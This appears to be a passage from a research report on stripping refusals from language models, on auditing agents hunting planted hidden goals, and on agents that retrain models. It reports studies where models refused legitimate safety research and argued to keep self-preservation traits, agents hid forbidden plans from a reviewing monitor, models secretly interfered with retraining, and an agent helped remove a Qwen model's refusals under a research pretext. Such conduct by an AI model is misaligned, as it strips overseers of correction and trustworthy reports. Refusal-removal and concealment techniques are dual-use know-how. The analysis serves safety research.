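A defense that defeated the standard edit would stop attackers who could only run a ready-made program, but those who understood the model might find another way. Knowledge of model internals would then be more useful to an attacker than it is now. Young gives an example in which an ordinary feature of the architecture interferes with the edit: the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of the refusal direction survive. When he adjusted one editing method to account for the rescaling, refusals in Gemma-4-31B fell by a further 19.9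 points, but the model lost much of its ability.

Kuo's figures support the same conclusion. On the undefended Llama, abliteration's success rate was 22 points higher than fine-tuning's, and on the version protected by TAR it was 33 points higher. On these figures, which count the best of many edits, a defense against one method therefore increases the marginal risk of the other.

But skilled attackers have this advantage only if every crude method fails, and so far none of these defenses has achieved that. ART left fine-tuning as effective as before. An attacker who can't find the refusal direction in a model defended by INSEP might retrain the model instead. Arbitrary-rank ablation also shows how quickly a program can replace expertise. Weidmann had to understand why direction-based edits were failing, but Heretic now uses his new method by default, and its users don't have to know how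 it works.

Defenders are also at a disadvantage because altered models can be copied. If a defense stops 99 of 100 people who try to edit a model, the one who succeeds can publish the result for the others to download. The defense could therefore make the supply of altered models depend more on experts, but do little to reduce it once the first expert succeeds.

Developers also have to train any defense into the weights before release, and attackers can then try new methods on the same weights for years. Young warns that defenses built around hiding or faking a direction may lose their value if attackers stop using directions.

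The balance is better for closed models, because users can't edit their weights. ReFAT would still help these models resist jailbreak prompts even if it protected poorly against weight edits. Stronger refusals are also dual-use. Yu and colleagues warn that an operator could use the same training to suppress any content the operator dislikes, harmful or not.

For open-weight models, Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will require removing the harmful knowledge rather than defending refusals. O'Brien and colleagues try to keep such knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data.

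## AI agents that investigate and alter models

People have chosen and run most experiments on model internals, even when a program such as Heretic automates part of the work. Since 2025, several research groups have had AI agents choose and run the experiments instead. Most of these agents only look for flaws in a model, but in August 2026 researchers reported agents that repair flaws by retraining the model.

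### Test models with planted flaws

Researchers can tell whether an agent has found a hidden flaw in a model only if they already know what the flaw is, so they plant one. They usually fine-tune an ordinary model until it shows an unwanted behavior, and often also train it to deny the behavior. Such models are known as model organisms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to the mice in which medical researchers induce a disease before they test a treatment on people.

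In an auditing game, one team plants a behavior in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Few people have the skills to be auditors, and each person can play a given game only once because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can replay the same game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how often it wins with and without a particular tool.

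### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic described three AI agents for auditing models. The first, the investigator, can chat with the target model, search its training data and examine its internals with interpretability tools. In one example, it suspected from the internal readings that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking questions.

Anthropic tested the investigator on a model with a goal it had learned to keep secret. The investigator found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. When the company ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Extra attempts alone could explain this gain. With a 13 percent chance of success each, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43).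 With many investigators, the harder problem is presumably recognizing which one is right.

Human teams had done better at the same game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden goal, although a team's work and a single agent run involve very different amounts of effort.

The other two agents study only how a model behaves. One writes tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies, and 88 percent of its attempts produced a test that could distinguish models with the behavior from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to read many transcripts to identify them. None of the three agents changed a model's weights.

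Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and training data search were key to the agent's success. It also warns that the results may not hold for other models, because it developed and tested the agent on the same game, and that planted behaviors may differ from those that arise by accident.

A similar agent can catch someone who uses fine-tuning to remove safeguards. In one example from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent examined a fine-tuned copy of OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1 and the 1,000 examples used to train it. The copy behaved almost normally unless given a particular instruction, but the agent recognized the pattern in the examples and rated the risk as critical. It worked from the training data and the model's answers, without examining the model's internals. This approach would suit a company that sells fine-tuning and can see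 its customers' data, but would be less useful to someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on thousands of ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. Because the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, this average captures a change that appears regardless of the input.

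The researchers then translated the difference into words and used it as a steering vector. One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the model with this difference changed a joke about a barista into one about cat coffee.

An agent based on GPT-5 received the list of words, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 requests, and could question both versions of the model. It had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Across 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The second ratio is so large mostly because the other agents almost never got the details right. It doesn't show how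 often this agent succeeded, since a rise from 1 to 30 percent and a rise from 3 to 90 percent would both be thirtyfold.

The researchers had done the reading and steering in advance. The agent interpreted the results and sent ordinary prompts, so it needed no access to the weights.

Minder and colleagues see their success partly as a warning about test models. They suspect the trace comes from training on examples that all share one subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. People who plant backdoors typically mix in ordinary examples, so the agent might do considerably worse on a real attacker's model than on these test models.

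### How much access to internals helps

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of test models to find out which tools help an auditing agent. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each copy either on conversations that show the behavior or on documents that describe it, and used one of two methods to train it not to confess. This produced 56 models.

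The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses it could make at the end was right. With only chat, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without using the target's internals.

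White-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, helped on only one of the four groups of models. The table shows how the average success rate with the five white-box tools differed from the rate with chat alone:

| How the target learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating discreet answers | Less than 1 point |
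| Documents | Also learning to avoid confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also learning to avoid confessions | −3.8 points |

A white-box tool can still make a large difference in a particular case. The agent found one model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. But two of the tools that don't use model internals raised its success rate to 15 of 16.

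The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the features pointed to the formats that programming problems use, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering toward honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. The steered models falsely reported faults, and the agent wasted effort on them. A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes. The agent used some tools to read activations and others to steer the models with vectors the researchers had prepared, but it never changed weights.

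These results look much weaker than Minder's, most likely because Minder's agent could compare the target with the original model, while the white-box tools in AuditBench examined only the target. Minder's agent also ran on a stronger model. Both studies found that some test models, particularly those trained on documents, are unusually easy to interpret.

Sheshadri and colleagues have published their 56 models together with the training data and the software that produced them, so anyone can download a system for planting a behavior in a model and training the model to conceal it. The added risk is probably small, because the method is ordinary fine-tuning and most of the behaviors are mild. Still, safety researchers built and released what an attacker would otherwise have had to build. Language models did much of the work, including writing the sample conversations and rewriting answers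 that revealed the planted behavior, although people designed the process.

### Agents that retrain models

Improving a model requires more access than auditing it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents with full write access to the weights of small open-weight models. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks.

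Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote it up, trained the target model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then see what the other four had tried and start again. Together the agents proposed 1,601 methods, all of which changed the weights through training.

The agents also used steering in 24 percent of the methods. To strengthen refusals against jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction, which abliteration removes. They worked from the paper by Arditi and colleagues.

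Knowledge of internals seems to have helped with sycophancy. In separate runs on that failure, the researchers restricted what the agents could do. The table shows how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the best method closed:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
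| The same, plus training the model to match its own better answers | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

In the last row, the winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to imitate the copy. Most of the improvement came from this training, and steering made the copy a useful target for it. Each row comes from a single run on one small model, so the gap between the last two rows may be partly due to chance.

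### How the researchers measured success

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Shares of 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.26, but their geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 0.02, which is 0.1. If a method makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its total score is zero.

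This rule matters because agents given only one benchmark to improve learned very little of general use. In one test, they closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same failure, they closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other.

The agents never saw the test questions, and for each failure the researchers kept one further benchmark entirely secret. The top method beat the original model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. The methods mitigated the failures, but in many cases much of the failure remained. On sycophancy, the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap.

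A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the new model was clearly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With samples of only 200 to 300 questions, a drop of 10 points could pass. The winning method lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

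The researchers confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed proposals. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is only modest reassurance about agents with this much access.

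In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The agent could supply training data but couldn't invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version of the model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This shows that an agent with a developer's access can change the behavior of closed frontier models, not only small open ones.

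### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

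The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test their proposals. They had up to eight hours to write one, which the research team then carried out as written. This was a severe handicap because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fails to improve one of several benchmarks scores zero. An agent can see the zero and fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

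The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. Some of the agents' lead may be due to this kind of luck, although their success on the secret benchmarks shows that not all of it is.

The researchers accept most of these objections and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that safety researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. Their narrower claim, which is well supported, is that an agent can try far more methods than a person and costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that for problems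 with good benchmarks, progress was limited by testing ideas rather than by coming up with them.

### From repair to removal

A search found no published measurements of how agents perform when told to remove a model's refusals or plant a hidden behavior, though some may exist. Any conclusion that the agents that repaired these models could also damage models is therefore an inference from their success at repair.

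The evidence fairly strongly suggests that the agents could also remove refusals. They already worked with the refusal direction, had write access to the weights and improved whatever score they were given, and a benchmark of how often a model refuses can equally be used to measure how often it complies. Removing refusals is also easier than the task they were given, which was to fix several aspects of a failure without doing much damage elsewhere. Microsoft's researchers removed most refusals by training on a single request.

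Some of the agents' success, however, came from the system around them. The researchers supplied the benchmarks, a scoring service, a survey of the literature and a forum for sharing results. Without the survey or the forum, the agents did worse on sycophancy, though this finding again rests on single runs. Someone working alone would have to build these resources or do without them.

*Claudini* (2026) provides the nearest measurement of offensive skill. Agents with access to a model's internals devised attacks that succeeded on up to 80 percent of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 50 percent for existing attacks. These attacks went through the model's input, so they are evidence that agents can improve on published attacks, but only indirect evidence about editing weights.

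The only direct account is an anecdote from Ayyub, a forum user, who reports that the coding agent Claude Code readily helped him get past the refusals of an open-weight Qwen model when he gave research as a loose excuse. He doesn't say how many times he tried or how good the altered model's answers were.

Even if agents can do this reliably, they would give attackers little extra help with most open-weight models, because public tools already remove refusals with one command. An agent would help more with a model that resists those tools, because attackers have so far needed some expertise to find another way. The automated researchers already worked by trial and error, using the scores of earlier methods to choose the next one.

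### Agents that refuse or interfere

An agent might also refuse the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and asked them to monitor or change the behavior of an AI model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often.

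The two models' refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. They refused much more often when the aim was, for example, to reduce a model's self-preservation or change its values than when it was to improve its mathematics. Sometimes they argued that the behavior was worth keeping. At other times they said that an AI system shouldn't help train itself, or that changes this broad needed human approval. When a model was working alone and received automatic reminders to continue, it sometimes stopped refusing after two or three.

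The people who requested these changes considered them repairs, and nobody has published comparable figures for requests to remove safeguards. If Ayyub's experience is typical, an agent may refuse to help with a safety project that sounds harmful but help with a jailbreak that sounds like research. Whether it refuses depends on how it interprets the request, which the person making the request can influence.

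Agents can also interfere with work on a model in secret, which is harder to detect than a refusal. In a simulated project to train certain internal representations out of a model, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that 12 models interfered without permission in about 100 of 240 runs, 12 times in secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of the 12 secret cases. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would provoke this behavior, and Gemini often suspected a test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would interfere in ordinary work. But a laboratory that lets an agent edit its models would need to check what the agent changed, even when the agent reports that it followed instructions.

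## Whether an interpretability agent can be called domain-restricted

The agents that researchers have used to audit and repair models run on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5. Calling such an agent domain-restricted may mean that it lacks abilities outside interpretability, or only that its operator uses it for nothing else. An agent restricted in the first sense seems safer than one that is good at everything, because if it is poor at hacking and biology, no instruction could get it to write a working cyberattack or improve a pathogen.

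### The case for narrow researchers

This argument has some merit. People can directly misuse a narrow agent in fewer ways, so its developer has fewer dangers to test for. An agent with poor hacking skills is also less likely to break out of the software environment its operator confines it to.

In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version that would be useful. Leike argued that the system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas, and people often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with one. He also argued that it wouldn't need access to the real world or the open internet.

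In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu write that "we only need 'narrower' AI systems" with human-level abilities in the relevant domains. They expect these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems.

Both posts include a caveat that weakens the case. Leike worried that a system very similar to his alignment researcher might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because most experimental work on alignment resembles ordinary machine learning research. According to the OpenAI post, the least capable models that can help with alignment may already be too dangerous if they aren't properly aligned. The "relevant domains" may therefore be broad, including programming and training new models.

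Interpretability is narrower than alignment research, so the argument about domain restriction might apply better to it. But an agent that edits models still has to write and debug programs, and finding faults in programs is a large part of hacking. A developer could probably keep knowledge of biological threats out of an agent by filtering its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their models. It would be much harder to keep an agent from hacking well without also making it worse at programming.

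### From narrow systems to general ones

Narrowness gets less attention in later proposals. In 2023 OpenAI announced that its goal was "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected to automate one type of task after another across the whole team, until AI systems did 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks. If people's time is the only bottleneck, automating 99 percent of the work lets the same staff produce 100 times as much, and automating 99.9 percent lets them produce 1,000 times as much. A system that can do this needs nearly all the skills of a research team. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for research at or above the level of top human experts.

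Leike had moved to Anthropic by January 2026. He describes the automated researcher in *Alignment is not solved* as "a bunch of incremental improvements to the existing models". He reports that Claude already writes almost all of the research code and does most of the transcript reading, and that it has passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

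These are general-purpose models that happen to be useful for research. If laboratories build automated researchers from such models, the agents will have broad abilities, so any restriction will have to come from how people use them.

### An agent that corrects models on request

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) gives a concrete design for an interpretability agent that would let experts in other fields correct a model without knowing how it works inside. Barez presents it as a research agenda, not a finished system.

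The design has three parts. The target is the model the expert uses. The investigator is a second language model, trained to read the target's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The agent turns the expert's requests into operations and chooses the tools, which may include steering, erasing a concept or editing weights.

Suppose a doctor asks the target whether a patient should have surgery, and then asks what it took into account. The investigator lists the patient's heart condition, age, hair color and body mass index. The doctor replies that hair color shouldn't matter. The agent turns this into the question "Is hair color influencing this decision?" with the desired answer "No". The software then adjusts the target's weights so that the investigator answers "No" when it reads the new activations.

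Before making such a change permanent, the agent tries several methods on separate test cases, estimates their side effects and asks the user to approve its choice. Afterwards it checks whether the fix worked and whether the target model lost other abilities. It also checks whether the same bias has returned in a new form, since a model that no longer relies on a patient's age, for example, might start relying on the date of birth.

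These checks are sensible but have gaps. In the hair-color example, the system confirms the fix by querying the same investigator that guided the edit. The edit might have changed what the investigator can read without changing how the target produces its recommendations. Comparing those recommendations for patients who differ only in hair color would be safer, and Barez's wider plan does include behavioral tests on varied patients.

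User approval also protects against some errors better than others. A doctor can judge whether hair color is medically relevant, but can't tell whether the edit has also weakened the target model's refusals. The system is meant for people who don't understand model internals, so someone else would have to check for that.

Barez acknowledges that permanent changes can compound. If each correction had an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such harm after 100 corrections would be 63 percent. Barez also wants corrections to withstand hostile prompts and further training, but a system that achieved this might make mistaken or malicious edits last just as long as correct ones.

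In the agenda, Barez says that tools for finding what makes a model safe could also help someone remove its safety features, and calls for access controls and responsible disclosure.

### Four kinds of restriction

An operator can limit what an agent knows, what people may ask it to do, which models it may work on and what its output can change. This division is this report's own, as is the argument that follows from it. The table applies the division to Barez's design and to the agents that Chen and colleagues built to repair alignment failures.

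| Limit on | Barez's design | Chen and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probably little, since the agent must understand experts in other fields | Little: the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could search the web |
| Task | Explanations and corrections that an expert requests | Reducing a specified kind of failure, under fixed rules |
| Target | The model the expert uses | Mostly small open-weight models |
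| Output | Permanent changes to a model in use, plus records that others can reuse | Changes to test models, which a separate program scores |

Chen and colleagues enforced the task's limits with an AI monitor that read each agent's code before the code ran. The monitor rejected any method that trained the target on answers from the agent itself or another frontier model, used benchmark data, or relied on a larger model to generate data. Approval covered only the exact code submitted, so an agent that changed its program had to resubmit it. The agents did useful work under these rules without anyone limiting what they knew.

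An agent restricted to certain models can still affect others. Barez suggests that experts' corrections, stored as questions with desired answers, could become training data for future models. A bad correction could then spread to models the agent never had access to.

An agent can also do harm without changing any weights, because people act on its reports. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. A developer who believed such an assessment might release a dangerous model. The risk comes largely from tasks whose results are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues consider their own project comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark measures whether a repair worked.

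A similar problem can arise when agents explain a model's features. In their survey, Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat the same mistake across every feature it analyzes, while human investigators are somewhat more likely to make different mistakes. This risk depends little on what the system knows about other subjects.

### An agent that knows no biology

Limiting an agent's knowledge doesn't limit the damage its output can do. In a hypothetical example, an operator gives the agent two sets of activations, labeled only A and B, and asks for the direction that separates them. The agent subtracts one set's average from the other's, as Arditi and colleagues did, and returns (0, 0.8, −0.6).

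The agent has no information about what these numbers represent, so it does the same calculation whether set A came from flattering answers or harmful requests. Removing the direction might make the model more candid in the first case and stop it from refusing harmful requests in the second.

Suppose that the direction does control refusal, and that the operator removes it from a model whose developer filtered biological threats out of the training data. The edited model will respond to questions about pathogens, but its answers will contain little useful information. The operator then does the same to a model trained without the filter and, to keep the example simple, gets the same three numbers. This second edited model might give real help to someone planning an attack.

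The agent would score about 25 percent by guessing on a biology exam with four options per question. The possible harm ranges from very little to a great deal depending on which model the operator edits, but the agent's score would be the same in every case. A low score therefore can't set an upper limit on the harm.

The agent's ignorance limits what it can add to a model. An editor who inserts a fact with ROME has to supply the new answer, so an agent that knows no biology can't teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But it can release knowledge that the model already has. Barez and colleagues point out that even a model trained without dangerous knowledge may get it through external tools, such as a search system.

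Keeping an agent ignorant of the domain can remove a safeguard. An agent that understands biology might recognize that a request concerns pathogens and refuse to help, though current agents refuse inconsistently. An agent that sees only unlabeled numbers has no reason to refuse, so its operator needs someone else to check what the edit is for.

### The same agent and two models

One agent could have access to two models. The first is a small public model with 1,000 altered copies already in circulation. The second is an unreleased, far more capable model whose weights are on its developer's computers and which only the agent can change. The agent would have the same knowledge in both cases and the same task of finding whatever produces refusals and testing it by removing it.

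With the public model, the agent adds one altered copy to the 1,000 that already exist. Its version may be slightly better than the others, but anyone who wanted a model without refusals could already download one, so the marginal risk is close to zero.

In the case of the unreleased model, the agent has created something that no one could have obtained before. A description of the agent's field of work would not reveal this.

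The edited copy would be dangerous only if someone misused it inside the company, stole it or released it by mistake. If the company offered it to customers, the company's filters would still check their requests. The company could also delete the copy, which no one can do with 1,001 public ones.

A developer's staff can usually change its unreleased models too. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that because simple interventions work so well, "making an evil version of Claude" that is just as smart and agentic "would be pretty easy", presumably for someone with Anthropic's access. The agent therefore adds less risk inside the company than the example suggests. The added risk may still be considerable, because an employee who planned to misuse a model might otherwise need help from colleagues, who might object or report it. An agent with permission to edit the weights could replace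 those colleagues. This is speculation, since there is no published case of it.

### Arguments that the risk is small

For most open-weight models, an agent that can remove refusals gives attackers very little, because anyone can already do this with Heretic. This is a reasonable defense of calling the agent domain-restricted, but it applies only to edits that someone has automated and models that hobbyists can download. An agent that an operator connects to an unreleased model has both the skill and the access to modify it, however many hobbyists have the same skill.

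Even random steering vectors sometimes make a model comply with harmful requests, so write access can be enough to bypass safeguards without any understanding of the model. Some may therefore argue that access matters more than skill. This is a strong argument for controlling permissions, but it doesn't support calling an interpretability agent "domain-restricted", because that term describes a field of work, not a permission. Interpretability agents also need some write access to test what causes a model's behavior.

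An operator can reduce the danger by letting the agent make only temporary changes to an isolated copy of the model. The agent's skill still matters, though, because anyone with write access to another copy can apply a vector that the agent finds.

The argument that these agents help defenders more than attackers is harder to dismiss. Defenders often have the original model, the training data and time to work before release, and an agent can use all three. Attackers usually have fewer of these resources and more alternatives to editing the model. If defenders gain more, that is a good reason to build these agents.

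The balance of benefits across a whole field is weak evidence about the worst that one agent could do with access to one capable model, so it doesn't show that any particular agent needs few restrictions. Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, but they still control who handles them. Some improvements also help attackers and defenders in the same way. Barez and colleagues warn that more precise editing makes attacks more likely to go undetected, because an edit with fewer side effects is harder to notice.

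The objections rule out the claim that all interpretability agents are dangerous. An agent that can only read a small public model, and whose findings are checked by a researcher, poses little risk even if it runs on a very capable general model. A far less capable agent could do more damage if it could edit a model that thousands of people rely on.

### What a defensible label would specify

A reliable label would have to cover all four limits. It should describe the agent's abilities, because an agent that is good at hacking may be able to get around the other three limits. That description should be based on tests of the agent with the tools it will use, because an instruction to work only on interpretability is not evidence that the agent can't do anything else.

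For the task, the label should state which changes the agent may attempt and who or what checks its plans. Chen and colleagues' rule that approval lapses when the code changes is a good model for this. The label should also name the exact version of each target model, the dangerous abilities that tests have found in it and the tools it can use. The label should expire when the target or the agent changes. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators reassess automated analyses after developers fine-tune the target or improve the system that analyzed it.

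The limits on output need the most detail. An operator should specify whether the agent may read activations, change them temporarily or change weights, and whether it works on an isolated copy or a model in use. To call the agent domain-restricted, the operator also has to specify where the agent's vectors, edited weights, training records and reports may go, and who may act on them.

Someone then has to check that the agent keeps to these limits. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of automated explanations, for example 5 percent. This is reasonable for estimating an error rate, but a 5 percent sample will miss a single harmful edit in a large batch 19 times out of 20. A reviewer other than the agent should therefore check every permanent change, compare the weights before and after, and keep the old version so the operator can restore it.

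If a hospital used Barez's system, the label might say that the agent can test changes on an isolated copy, without internet access, of one version of the diagnostic model. A doctor and an engineer would both have to approve any permanent change, and no vectors, edited weights or training records could leave the hospital without a separate review.
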